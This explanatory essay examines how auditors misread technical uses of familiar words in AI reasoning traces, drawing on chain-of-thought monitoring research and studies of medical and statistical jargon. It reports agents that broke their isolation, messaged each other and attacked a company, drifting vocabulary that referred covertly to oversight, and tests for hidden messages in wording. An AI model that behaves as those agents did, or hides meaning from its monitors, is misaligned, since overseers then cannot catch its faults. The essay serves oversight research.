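# False comprehension: when overseers misread familiar words used as technical terms

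## What false comprehension is and where reasoning traces invite it

False comprehension is the mistaken belief that one has understood a passage. Familiar words often cause it. A reader who knows the everyday sense of "significant" may not notice that the writer intended a technical sense, which is a special meaning that a word has in a field, in a project or in one model's reasoning. The problem is easier to notice with an unfamiliar word like "heteroscedastic", because the reader knows they don't understand it and can look it up. Statistics teachers have long seen false comprehension in their students. It now also matters for the oversight of AI systems, because developers and outside investigators check those systems partly by reading their reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, which are the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

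The trace below is invented. Its writer is an agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The agent had to find out whether a new text-message reminder reduced missed appointments at a group of clinics, where half of the bookings got the new reminder and half got the old one.

> Patients missed 11.6% of appointments with the new reminder and 11.9% with the old, across 500,000 bookings (p = 0.001). The effect is significant. The shrinkage estimator for the effect at each clinic is biased, but I'm using it anyway. The clinics' baseline rates are a nuisance, so I'm leaving them out of the summary.

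An auditor without statistical training may take "significant" in its everyday sense of large or important, pass the step, and perhaps tell the clinics that the reminder works well. In statistics, a result is significant when a difference at least this large would rarely turn up if the reminder had no effect. Here it would turn up about once in 1,000 trials. A significant effect can still be small, and the new reminder saved three appointments per 1,000 bookings. With 5,000 bookings instead of 500,000, the same difference in percentages could not have been distinguished from chance.

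"Biased" misleads the auditor in the other direction. A biased person or method favours one side unfairly, so the agent seems to be knowingly using a slanted method. To a statistician, an estimator (a rule for computing an estimate from data) is biased when its average over repeated samples differs from the true value. A biased estimator can still be the better choice, because an estimator's mean squared error equals its variance plus the square of its bias. An unbiased rule with a variance of 4 has a mean squared error of 4. A shrinkage rule, which pulls noisy clinic figures towards the overall average, might have a bias of 1 and a variance of 1, for an error of 2. With those numbers, the agent chose well and the auditor raised a false alarm.

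The last two sentences of the trace are about nuisance parameters, which are quantities that a statistical model has to include to get the answer right but that nobody asked about. Summaries routinely leave them out. To a reader who doesn't know the term, these sentences look even worse than the earlier ones, as if the agent were hiding figures that annoy it.

An auditor who knows statistics can still misread the word. The agent could have meant "nuisance" in the ordinary sense and dropped the baseline rates because they spoiled the result. An auditor who assumed the technical sense out of habit would then miss a real fault. The agent's code would show which sense it meant.

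### Four outcomes of reading a passage

Two questions sort the possible outcomes: whether the reader claims to understand, and whether the reader has the meaning right.

| | Meaning right | Meaning wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to understand | Sound comprehension. The auditor takes "biased" to mean "off target on average" and judges the step on that basis. | False comprehension. The auditor takes "biased" to mean "unfair" and reports misconduct. |
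| Does not claim to understand | Unclaimed comprehension. The auditor guesses the statistical sense but is unsure and asks. | Recognised non-understanding. The auditor cannot place the word, or distrusts the guess, and asks. |

The rows are based on claims because an observer can record a claim but not a belief. This matters most for a model monitor, a language model that reads another model's work to check it. Whether or not a monitor has beliefs, a verdict that marks no passage as unclear is in effect a claim to understand. Counts of passages in the four cells can also be used to calculate error rates.

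Both of the right-hand cells occurred in a real audit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators put angle brackets around the parts of their paraphrase where they were unsure what the trace meant. But they took "PHASEONE" for a phase in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI, in mid-August, that it was the name of an agent. The name usually referred to one that had sent hundreds of work assignments to others, so a reader who takes it for a phase misses that an agent was organising the work.

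Research on dialogue makes the same distinction between failing to understand and misunderstanding. Danieli's *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes a telephone system for Italian train times. When noise garbled a caller's words, the system got no interpretation, detected the failure at once and asked the caller to repeat. When it misrecognized "Roma" as "Arona", it had a usable interpretation and continued. The error was discovered only because the system repeated the name aloud and the caller objected.

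In ordinary conversation, each turn shows how its speaker understood the turn before, which lets the other party catch a misreading, as Schegloff explains in *Repair after Next Turn*. According to Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, people start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Some errors still go unnoticed. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025) examines conversations in which one person guides another along a route and their two maps differ. It reports that 1.8% of the expressions referring to a landmark were misunderstood, and warns that unnoticed misunderstandings may last unless later talk exposes them.

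Nothing in a stored trace corrects an auditor who misreads it. The auditor could question the model afterwards, but someone who feels no doubt has no reason to. False comprehension is therefore the dangerous case for oversight, because recognised non-understanding takes time but leads to a question, while false comprehension leads straight to a verdict. The direction of the error also matters. A false alarm over "biased" will probably reach a second reader, who may know some statistics, but a trace passed because "significant" was misread gets no further review. Abbaschian adds that evidence is weakest for misunderstandings that nobody notices, so an audit team's list of known misreadings will tend to be incomplete.

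### Who reads reasoning traces, and why

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why traces are worth reading. Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer architecture, in which information passes from lower to higher layers as the model produces each piece of text. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only through text the model has already written. Long chains of reasoning therefore have to pass through the trace, which works as a kind of memory. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good final answers, developers typically leave the trace ungraded. This helps oversight because training puts less pressure on the model to make its reasoning look innocent, but it also means the reward doesn't depend on whether an outsider can follow the wording.

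Automated monitors do most of this reading, flagging suspicious passages so that a developer can block an action or review it more closely. Korbak and colleagues say this monitoring can catch misbehaviour, pick up early signs of unwanted goals, and find faults in the tests that developers run on models. Their examples of misbehaviour include traces with the words "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". A monitor can catch these because the model used the words in their everyday sense.

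Outside investigators also read traces, usually with help. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The investigators then spot-checked what they could. When an agent misreads a word, the mistake reaches the investigators in a fluent summary, without the original word that might have revealed it.

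Many readers never see the raw trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish it from a processed version, such as a provider's summary, and from the explanation that a user sees on screen. They warn that a summary may drop hedges and self-corrections and may look more coherent than the reasoning was. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what providers release. OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries. Anthropic offers raw, summarised and hidden settings. Google shows full traces in its console but not to programs that call its models. If a summariser changes "biased" to "unfair", an auditor who reads only the summary gets the everyday sense, even if the trace used the technical one.

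Traces have recently become harder to use for oversight. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI acknowledged a substantial decrease in how well monitors can use the traces of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, but described its traces as legible.

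### Where special meanings come from

Special meanings in a trace come from three sources: the vocabulary of a field, labels that someone coins for a single task or project, and changes in a model's word use during training. In practice, these sources differ in where a reader unsure of a word's meaning could find the definition.

A textbook is enough to explain a field's vocabulary. Kaplan and Rogness, in *Increasing Statistical Literacy by Exploiting Lexical Ambiguity of Technical Terms*, call a term lexically ambiguous when its technical and everyday meanings differ, and they find many such terms in statistics. A list in *Adapting and Adopting High Impact, Little Time (HILT) Activities* (2018) includes "error", "normal", "independent", "confidence", "population", "significant" and "bias". Dunn (2016) tells teachers to cover the terms that students "know" but that have new meanings. Other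 fields have such terms too. For example, an agent that sets out to minimise "regret" is probably using a term from decision theory for the gap between the reward it got and the best reward it could have got.

Labels that agents make up during a task can't be looked up in a textbook. The agents in METR's investigation had to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", to prove that they had broken into a test target by a prescribed route. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it, and they called such a scorer "causal". They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by a forbidden route. A layperson might read "poisoned" in its everyday sense, but a machine learning specialist can also mistake it for the field's usual term for training data that an attacker has tampered with. The agents' own messages explain what they meant, but an auditor who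 sees only an extract may not have the relevant passage.

In semantic drift, a model gradually changes what it uses a word to mean, and the new meaning may not be defined anywhere. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), the OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to oversight and feedback as training went on, and that spotting this took extensive manual review. A reader can recover such a meaning only by comparing many uses. Korbak and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a model gives its words completely different meanings that nobody can decode. They think current models are far from it, because training on human text strongly inclines them towards ordinary usage. The extreme case may even be less of a worry for false comprehension, because a wholesale change of meanings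 would probably produce visible nonsense, while a change in a few nouns leaves sentences that still read well.

### Legibility, faithfulness and correct reading

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a trace. Davies and Bearman propose scoring it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using a language model grader calibrated with human ratings. They state that the score measures only readability. The clinic trace would probably score well. They also remark that text which strays from standard English is immediately apparent on inspection, which is true of strange tokens and broken grammar but not of a common word used in an uncommon sense.

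Roytburg and Sridhar (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, use the term differently, for how thoroughly and precisely a trace sets out what the model did. They measure it by testing whether weaker models can finish the task from incomplete traces. Across 84,000 traces from 12 models, the traces of the highest-performing models ranked among the lowest on this measure. The measure comes closer to comprehension, since it depends on what a reader can do with the text. But a weaker model might finish the task while misreading a word that the task didn't depend on.

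A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, sets a stricter standard that also requires the steps to be sound. It describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but analysis of its internal workings showed that the hint had driven the answer and the written steps had contributed little. A mathematician could read every line of that derivation correctly and still be wrong about why the model gave that answer. In the clinic example, by contrast, the auditor misreads a trace that may report exactly what the agent did and why.

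An overseer's mistake is therefore not evidence that a trace is unfaithful. In one case reported by Li and colleagues, a model wrote that null characters inside a string would make some code overflow its memory. A jury of three language models had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, and unanimously accepted the analysis. Human reviewers rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. The jury misjudged an argument rather than misreading a word, but its error shows that a reader with all the relevant material can accept a claim it should have questioned, whether or not the trace is faithful. A correct answer doesn't show that the steps are valid either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) finds that correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems often come with invalid traces, and that this happens more often on harder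 problems.

Misreading can also distort tests of faithfulness. Davies and Bearman recommend a test for messages hidden in a model's choice of words. The tester rewords the trace while keeping its apparent meaning, then checks whether the model does worse at its task. A drop in performance suggests that the exact wording carried hidden content. But if the tester mistakes a technical use of "biased" for the everyday one and rewrites it as "unfair", the trace loses information, and the model may do worse for that reason alone.

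## How often people misread familiar words used as technical terms

The best measurements of this error come from medicine, where a patient who takes a word in its everyday sense can mistake good news for bad or bad news for good. Others come from a national survey about the word "significant" and from university courses. None of these studies used reasoning traces, so the rate among auditors could be higher or lower. Many also recorded only the meaning a reader took from a word, not whether the reader claimed to understand it, so their results don't directly show how often false comprehension occurs.

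### Medical phrases at a state fair

Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, tested 13 phrases that clinicians use with patients. They surveyed 215 adults with no medical or nursing training over three days at the 2021 Minnesota State Fair. About half read the phrases on a tablet and the rest heard a voice actor speak most of them, but scores differed little between the two groups. On some questions, respondents said whether a phrase was good news or bad news, or chose "unsure", and on others they wrote down what the doctor meant. After each question, they rated their confidence in their answer on a four-point scale from "not at all confident" to "certain".

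Of 215 people, 207 knew that a "negative" cancer screening result meant they did not have cancer, and 143 knew that "your nodes are positive" meant the cancer had spread. Only 89 recognised "neuro exam is grossly intact" as good news. "Grossly" here means "in general", but the researchers suspect that people thought of something unpleasant. Just 44 knew that "impressive" findings on an X-ray are usually bad news. Only four knew that an "occult infection" is a hidden infection, and more than four thought it had something to do with a curse.

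These scores run from 96% to 2%, so an auditor can't tell how many readers will get a word wrong just from knowing that it has two senses. "Negative" suggests bad news in everyday speech, yet almost everyone understood it in the screening question. Gotlieb and colleagues suspect that people had learned the medical sense from Covid testing during the pandemic. People also did fairly well with "unremarkable", said of a chest X-ray, giving 171 correct answers, perhaps because a patient who takes the word in its everyday sense, that nothing stands out, will probably still hear it as good news.

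The survey also gave the same people the same information in technical and in plain words. When the doctor said "your blood culture was negative", 186 respondents understood. When the doctor said that blood tests showed no infection, 208 did. At least 22 people therefore understood the plain sentence but not the technical one, so their difficulty was with the wording. Respondents were also less confident about the technical version, and some evidently noticed that "negative" might be a problem. On a scale from 1 to 4, average confidence was 3.0 for the technical wording and 3.6 for the plain wording among those who heard the sentences, and 2.7 and 3.3 among those who read them.

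### Why a wrong answer isn't always false comprehension

Two of the phrases contained terms with no everyday meaning. Only 20 people knew that "febrile" means feverish, and only 24 understood "NPO", a Latin abbreviation for "nothing by mouth". Accuracy was lower for these terms than for "impressive", and much lower than for "grossly intact". But a patient who doesn't know "NPO" will probably ask what it means, while a patient who thinks an "impressive" X-ray is good news won't see a need to ask.

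A patient who knows they don't understand a word and a patient who confidently misreads it get the same accuracy score. Suppose 10% of readers can define each of two words. For one word, the other 90% write "no idea", and for the other word they write a wrong definition and feel sure of it. The scores are identical, but only the second word causes false comprehension. The published counts from the state fair give only the number of correct answers for each phrase, so the 126 people who failed "grossly intact" include both those who chose "unsure" and those who took it for bad news. Some of the correct answers may also be guesses, since a respondent who had no idea could choose "good news" and be right.

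Confidence ratings can separate confident errors from hesitant ones. Gotlieb and colleagues report that, in general, more confident respondents were more likely to be correct, which gives some support to relying on readers to flag their own doubts. This doesn't show that confident errors were rare, because the paper doesn't report what share of the wrong answers for each phrase were given with high confidence. If 80% of confident answers and 40% of hesitant ones were right, for example, confidence would be a useful guide, but one in five confident answers would still be wrong.

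In the sample, 65% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about 35% of Americans. This difference may matter less than one would expect, because education was associated with better understanding of only two phrases, "unremarkable" and "nothing by mouth". Older respondents did worse on "impressive". Gotlieb and colleagues made 39 such comparisons and found seven associations at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about two, so no single association deserves much weight. They also did not give the survey to clinicians, who might have disagreed with the answer key. A doctor could call an X-ray impressive because a fracture had healed quickly, so the low score for that phrase may overstate how often people misread it.

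### An earlier British survey

Several of the phrases tested in Minnesota came from an older study, *Lay understanding of terms used in cancer consultations* (Chapman, Abraham and colleagues, 2003). It tested terms from 50 videotaped consultations on 105 randomly selected people in an English seaside resort. Only 52% understood that "the tumour is progressing" was not good news, compared with 79% in Minnesota. For "positive" nodes, the figures were 43% and 67%.

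The comparison can't show which of several possible reasons explains the lower British scores. The surveys took place in different countries almost two decades apart. The Minnesota sample had many graduates, but Chapman and colleagues also described much of their sample as well educated. Covid testing could have taught people what a "positive" result is, but it is unlikely to have taught them that a "progressing" tumour is growing.

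Chapman and colleagues also asked respondents how confident they were that they understood the terms, and the respondents were fairly confident. The researchers concluded that doctors who ask patients whether they understand will probably overestimate how much the patients have taken in. But their survey does not yield a rate of false comprehension either, because it grouped "don't know" answers with partial understanding. For example, the survey found that 44% understood "seedlings", a euphemism for the spread of cancer. The University of Sussex's *Doctors using confusing language in cancer consultations* (2003) reports that three in ten had a poor understanding of it. The remaining quarter or so were partly right or said they didn't know, so not everyone outside the 44% got the word wrong.

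### Studies that recorded claims and meanings together

Fitzpatrick, Lutchman-Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Words and meanings in cancer communication*, come closest to measuring false comprehension directly. They questioned 292 members of the public in public places in and around a city in South Wales. Participants imagined hearing a doctor use eight terms, wrote down what they thought each one meant, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers counted wrong meanings separately from "don't know" answers because they considered a wrong meaning potentially more dangerous, particularly when the patient is sure of it.

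| Term | Full or partial understanding | Misunderstood | Said they didn't know | Usual confidence of those who misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | 26% | 35% | 38% | Low |
| Benign | 66% | 27% | 7% | Low |
| Radical surgery | 69% | 24% | 7% | High |
| In remission | 77% | 20% | 3% | High |
| Positive | 81% | 12% | 7% | High |
| Metastasized | 36% | 9% | 56% | Low |
| Progressing | 90% | 7% | 3% | High |
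| Controlled | 92% | 5% | 3% | High |

Most people said they didn't know the opaque word "metastasized", which means that the cancer has spread, and those who got it wrong usually had little confidence in their answer. People took "radical" surgery, which aims to remove all the diseased tissue, to mean fast or ground-breaking surgery. Those who misunderstood "positive" or "progressing" thought the doctor was giving them good news. People who misread any of these three familiar words were usually confident. Fitzpatrick and colleagues point out that a patient can't work out the medical meanings of these words from general English, and they consider such terms the most likely to cause critical misunderstandings.

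The last column shows the most common confidence level in each group, not the share of people at that level. The researchers merged the five-point scale into three levels, so the most common level must contain at least a third of the answers. High confidence was the most common level among the 12% who misunderstood "positive", so between a third and all of them were confident, or 4% to 12% of respondents. For "radical surgery", the same reasoning gives 8% to 24%. For "margins" (the edges of the tissue that a surgeon removes around a tumour), low confidence was at least as common as high, so at most half of the 35% who misunderstood the word were confident. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from the published figures which word caused the most false comprehension. Some answers that the researchers classed as misunderstandings also showed doubt in their wording. One person thought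 that "margins" might be about keeping costs low, and added "unsure".

People also misunderstand terms in ways that the everyday sense doesn't explain. Those who got "benign" wrong thought the tumour was cancerous, although the everyday sense (gentle or harmless) would have led them to the right answer. As in Minnesota, education made little difference. People with a university-level education misunderstood an average of 1.27 of the eight terms, compared with 1.33 for people without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

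*Identifying Troublesome Jargon in Biology* reports an online survey of 263 students in two second-year biology courses at the University of British Columbia. Each student saw five terms at a time, picked at random from the course vocabulary. For each term, students answered yes or no to whether they recognised it and whether they understood it, then wrote a definition. Averaged across terms, students said they understood the term in 81% of answers, but only about 40% of their definitions were completely correct.

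The researchers recorded a mismatch when a student claimed to understand a term but could not define it, or denied understanding it but defined it correctly. Most mismatches were of the first kind. The average mismatch rate was 27.2% for the 20 terms that also have an everyday sense, such as "model" and "template", and 18.5% for 23 names of molecules and their parts, such as "tubulin". Because several terms were in both groups, the researchers did not test whether this gap could be due to chance. Responses to individual words fit the pattern. Every student who answered claimed to understand "dominant", "necessary" and "sufficient", while none claimed to understand "epitope", the part of a molecule that an antibody recognises, even though the instructors had used it several times in the course.

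But the students' wrong definitions were seldom the everyday ones. The exception was "adaptation", which students defined as adjusting to new surroundings rather than in its evolutionary sense, and the courses had also used that word loosely. Because the survey was about course vocabulary, it may have reminded students to look for a scientific meaning, which ordinary reading would not do. The result suggests that a familiar word can make readers feel they understand it even when they don't give it its everyday meaning.

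In *Patient's Information Needs and Understanding When Reading Anatomic Pathology Reports*, Dissanayake, Moss and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to auditing. They asked 15 people in a clinic waiting room to read three invented laboratory reports on tissue samples, think aloud, and underline any term they were unsure of. A pathologist then checked the meanings they gave. Participants were accurate 48% of the time when they said they were confident of knowing a term, and 38% when they were guessing, so confidence predicted accuracy only weakly. But the sample was very small, some of the terms were opaque rather than familiar, and the calculation covered only terms that participants had underlined, which were presumably the hardest in the report.

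In a real consultation, a misreading may come to light because the patient speaks up. Consolandi, Floris and colleagues (2025), in *The TouCAN Codebook*, analysed transcripts of 32 Italian consultations about pancreatic cancer and distinguished misunderstandings that somebody openly queried from those that nobody did. One patient asked what "lesion" meant because the word suggested an open wound, and the doctor replied that it was a growth. In another consultation, a doctor asked about allergies and the patient's partner mentioned seasonal ones. The doctor had meant drug allergies and learned of the misunderstanding only from the answer. The speakers eventually cleared up every vocabulary misunderstanding that the researchers identified, but a transcript contains no sign of a patient who misread a word and said nothing.

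### "Significant" and other statistical words

The invented clinic trace in the previous section depended on the word "significant", which is among the best-studied examples. Tromovitch (2015), in *The Lay Public's Misinterpretation of the Meaning of 'Significant'*, asked 1,103 American adults what scientists mean by it. Of the 611 who answered a multiple-choice question, only 8.5% chose the correct answer, that the finding differs from what one would expect by chance. Random guessing would have produced about 17%. Another 50.6% chose "large" or "important", the two options that matched the everyday sense, compared with about a third expected from guessing. People who simply didn't know the technical sense would have spread their answers more evenly, so the everyday sense was drawing respondents to the wrong answer.

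The remaining respondents wrote their own definitions. When the question used "significant" alone, 62.8% gave an everyday definition and 0.8% a correct one. When it used "statistically significant", the figures were 42.4% and 4.0%. Adding "statistically" seems to have led some readers away from the everyday sense, but it helped very few of them reach the technical one. Tromovitch did not measure confidence, and the multiple-choice question had no "don't know" option, so some of those who chose "large" or "important" may have known that they were guessing. In the written versions, 8% to 12% said without being prompted that they didn't know. When the others gave a definition without any sign of doubt, they were at least weakly claiming to understand the term.

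A smaller study shows what students think certain words mean when they start a statistics course. In *Lexical Ambiguity in Statistics*, Kaplan, Fisher and Rogness (2009) used a questionnaire to ask 67 students at an American university to define five words and use each in a sentence. The students completed it in the first week of term, before the instructor had discussed any of the words.

- **Association.** Of 65 students whose answers the researchers could classify, 36 described a group of people with a common purpose. Four had the statistical sense, in which particular values of one variable tend to go with particular values of another.
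- **Average.** Twenty-five of 64 wrote that it means typical or mediocre, 15 gave the mean and 11 the median.
- **Confidence.** Sixty-two of 66 described self-esteem or belief in someone or something. One gave a statistical meaning.
- **Random.** The most common answer, from 29 of 61, was something unplanned or haphazard. A statistician calls an event random when nobody can predict a single outcome but the long-run pattern of outcomes is known.
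- **Spread.** Twenty-five of 63 thought of scattering, 17 of covering something evenly, as with butter on toast, and 11 of the range between two numbers.

These figures show which meaning of a word comes to mind first, and are not error rates. The questionnaire gave no statistical context, so a student who described confidence as self-esteem had made no mistake. But a reader who doesn't notice the context is likely to use the first meaning that comes to mind. In the researchers' example, a student who thinks of spreading butter may look at a bar chart with uneven bars and say that the data have a large spread, when the statistical term refers to how far the values extend from side to side.

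Kaplan and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Durkin and Shire that tested reading in context. Ten-year-olds saw an ambiguous word in either a mathematical or an everyday sentence and chose its meaning from four options. When they got a mathematical sentence wrong, they often chose the everyday sense. They chose the mathematical sense for an everyday sentence significantly less often.

### Physics, chemistry and climate terms

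Physics takes many of its central terms from ordinary speech. "Work", for example, is the energy a force transfers when it moves something, so a person standing and holding a heavy box does no work on it, however tiring that is. *Unsupervised Methods for Domain Specific Ambiguity Detection*, by Lacerda Fontanella, Wartena and Friege, lists "energy", "power" and "momentum" as other examples, along with "solution", "polar" and "compound" in chemistry. It cites a 2003 study by Itza-Ortiz and colleagues in which students who were better at telling the everyday and technical senses apart also got higher test scores. That could mean that the ambiguity holds students back, or simply that students who know more physics also know its vocabulary.

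In their own survey, fourteen people with at least a master's degree in physics or physics teaching rated how far the meanings of 48 German nouns differ between physics and everyday use. The survey did not test how readers understood the words. Even these specialists missed some ambiguous words, such as *Platte* (a plate or board), which German newspapers very often use for a music album. An audit team that asks specialists to list its risky words should therefore expect gaps.

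Research on climate terms has mostly used interviews, which are better for learning how people misunderstand the terms than how often. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2021) telephoned 20 people in the United States and asked them about eight terms from the reports of the UN's climate panel, including "mitigation", "adaptation" and "tipping point". Many said they had never heard a term or didn't understand it. Others said they understood a term but connected it with topics other than climate change. In Anthropocene Magazine's *People don't know what climate experts are talking about* (2021), Bruine de Bruin says it would take a large survey to find out how common these misunderstandings are. *Public understanding of climate change terminology in Germany* (Wege, Bruine de Bruin and Kause, 2024) was a follow-up study with 24 Germans, also too few to estimate a rate.

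*How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding* (Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 285 people, most of them in Germany, who answered in English. Participants read climate change terms either in the original sentences or in versions with plainer wording. They rated how easy each term was, defined it, and rated their confidence in the definition. The researchers also checked each definition for confusion with a meaning from outside climate science. Plainer wording generally raised accuracy and confidence and reduced that confusion, though not for every term. Part of the gain in accuracy may be an artefact, because some of the new sentences contained the answer. The new sentence about "adaptation", for instance, included the words "like adjusting to climate change", which participants could copy into their definitions.

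### The rates side by side

The percentages below are not directly comparable because the studies counted different things. Only the studies of cancer terms in Wales, biology vocabulary and laboratory reports compare each reader's claim to understand a term with the meaning they gave for it.

| Study | Readers | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gotlieb and colleagues | 215 adults in the US | Correct answers about medical phrases | "Negative" screening 96%, "positive" nodes 67%, "grossly intact" 41%, "impressive" X-ray 20%, "occult infection" 2% |
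| Chapman and colleagues | 105 adults in the UK | Correct answers about cancer terms | "The tumour is progressing" 52% |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | 292 adults in the UK | Wrong meanings, with the usual confidence of those who gave them | Usually confident: "radical surgery" 24%, "in remission" 20%, "positive" 12%, "progressing" 7%, "controlled" 5%. Usually not confident: "margins" 35%, "benign" 27%, "metastasized" 9% |
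| *Identifying Troublesome Jargon in Biology* | 263 biology students | Mismatch between claimed understanding and the definition given, in either direction | Words with an everyday sense 27.2%, molecular terms 18.5% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 15 people in a US clinic waiting room | Accurate meanings among underlined terms | 48% when confident, 38% when guessing |
| Tromovitch | 1,103 adults in the US | Everyday sense given for "significant" in science | 42% to 63%, depending on the question |
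| Kaplan and colleagues | 67 statistics students | Statistical sense given for a word without context, before any teaching | "Association" 4 of 65, "confidence" 1 of 66 |

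## Why readers settle on the everyday meaning without noticing

Readers seldom choose deliberately between the meanings of a word. They settle on one within a fraction of a second, usually the one they have met most often, and read on. Blott, Rodd and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery from misinterpretations during online sentence processing*, illustrate this with the sentence "Sally worried that the ball was going to be too crowded for her liking." When a reader sees "ball", the meanings they know briefly become active in memory. Nothing earlier in the sentence indicates which is meant, so the reader takes the more common one, the round toy. A toy can't be crowded, so a reader who notices the mismatch has to work out that "ball" caused it, recover the word's rarer meaning of a formal dance, and fit that into the sentence.

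Blott and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 96 native English-speaking American students as they read sentences like this and judged whether each made sense. When the students first reached the noun, they looked at it for an average of 261 milliseconds if it was ambiguous and 257 if it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rayner and Duffy (1986), in *Lexical complexity and fixation times in reading*, also found that readers spent no longer on ambiguous nouns than on comparison words.

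The students showed signs of difficulty only after they had passed "crowded". When the noun was ambiguous, they looked back from the words just after "crowded" to an earlier part of the sentence in 39% of trials, compared with 32% when the noun was the unambiguous "town". They also took about 440 milliseconds longer to read sentences with an ambiguous noun, even when they judged those sentences correctly. A reader who picks the wrong meaning therefore depends on later text to reveal the mistake. In the clinic trace, the auditor reads "The effect is significant", and nothing in the rest of the trace contradicts the idea that the effect is large.

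### How frequency and context compete

Duffy, Morris and Rayner (1988) studied words like "ball", which have one common meaning and a rarer one. When the earlier part of the sentence was neutral, readers read these words as quickly as words with only one meaning. When the earlier part suggested the rarer meaning, as in "The orchestra arrived early for the ball", they looked at the word for longer. Psychologists call this delay the subordinate bias effect.

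Duffy and her colleagues proposed that a word's meanings become active at different speeds. The common meaning usually becomes active first, but a helpful context speeds up the rarer one. If the context speeds it up enough, both meanings become available at about the same time and the reader needs a moment to choose. Without that help, the common meaning is in place before the rarer one becomes available. A reader who slows down at the word has therefore probably begun to consider the rarer meaning, while one who is about to misread it may feel no hesitation.

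According to *The Processing of Lexical Ambiguity*, the delay occurs only for very lopsided words, whose rarer meaning comes to mind about 10% of the time in word association tests. Wiley and Rayner eliminated it with a strong context, but only for words whose rarer meaning was not too rare. Leinenger and Rayner (2013) also found that an ambiguous word caused less difficulty when readers had already met it in an earlier sentence.

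Bayes' rule shows how much context can change a reader's interpretation, although readers don't literally calculate. The odds of a meaning after seeing the context equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely the context is with that meaning than with its rival. Suppose an auditor has met "significant" in its everyday sense 19 times out of 20, so the odds of the technical sense start at 1 to 19. In the clinic trace, "p = 0.001" comes just before the word. If the auditor knows that this notation is 100 times more likely to accompany the technical sense, the odds rise to 100 to 19, a probability of about 84%. For an auditor who doesn't know what a p-value is, the odds stay at 1 to 19. For someone who has never learned the technical sense, the odds start at zero, and multiplying them by any number leaves them at zero.

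### Readers who don't know the technical sense

Readers can't select a meaning they don't know. At best, the context can show them that the meaning they know doesn't fit, and they can then guess or look the word up. One test sentence in the eye-tracking study used "bridge" to mean the card game. Only one student judged that it made sense, and Blott and colleagues dropped it from the analysis. Most of the students may not have known the game, or it may not have occurred to them.

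Knowing a word's everyday sense doesn't seem to make its other senses easier to learn. In *How well are primary and secondary meanings of L2 words acquired*, González-Fernández and Webb gave 36 Spanish-speaking students flashcards with new meanings of English words they already knew and with the main meanings of words they didn't know. Tests immediately afterwards and a week later showed that the two were equally hard to learn. An auditor who knows the everyday sense of "biased" may therefore find its technical sense as hard to learn as an unfamiliar word like "heteroscedastic".

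Mićović and Beko (2022), in *Polysemy-Related Problems in ESP Students*, asked 35 forensic engineering students in Belgrade to translate English words, each shown in a sentence, that they would soon meet in a police English course. All of them could translate "solution" when it meant the answer to a problem, but only 11% could when it meant a liquid with something dissolved in it, although most had studied chemistry at school. For "plant", 77% knew the living thing, 26% the factory and 11% the evidence someone hides in a suspect's belongings.

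These scores probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the students had to produce a Serbian equivalent. Serbian has no single noun for planted evidence, for example, so a student could have understood the sentence and still failed to translate it. The test also didn't record how sure the students were. But Mićović and Beko say that such words often go unnoticed in the classroom, because learners assume they already know them and teachers assume learners will ask if something seems odd.

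In a study by Bensoussan and Laufer (1984), which Mićović and Beko summarise, learners who knew one meaning of a word kept to it even when it made no sense in the context. Learners usually know that words in their own language can have several meanings, but they seldom suspect this of words in the language they are learning.

### Why the check against the sentence often fails

Native speakers who know both meanings also fail to recover the right one. In the eye-tracking study, students accepted 92% of the sensible sentences with an unambiguous noun but only 64% of those with an ambiguous one. Their errors were mostly the safer kind, because a student who rejected the sentence about the crowded ball had noticed a problem but hadn't found the meaning that resolved it.

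The accuracy score can't reveal the more dangerous error, because a student who pictured a toy and didn't notice that toys can't be crowded would have pressed "makes sense" and been marked correct. The nonsense sentences in the same study, such as one in which Sally worried that "the bird" would be too crowded, better show how often readers miss a clash. Students accepted 14% of such sentences as sensible, and 21% when the unsuitable noun was ambiguous, like "rule", even though their only task was to decide whether a sentence made sense. Some of them may have pressed the wrong button or thought of a far-fetched interpretation.

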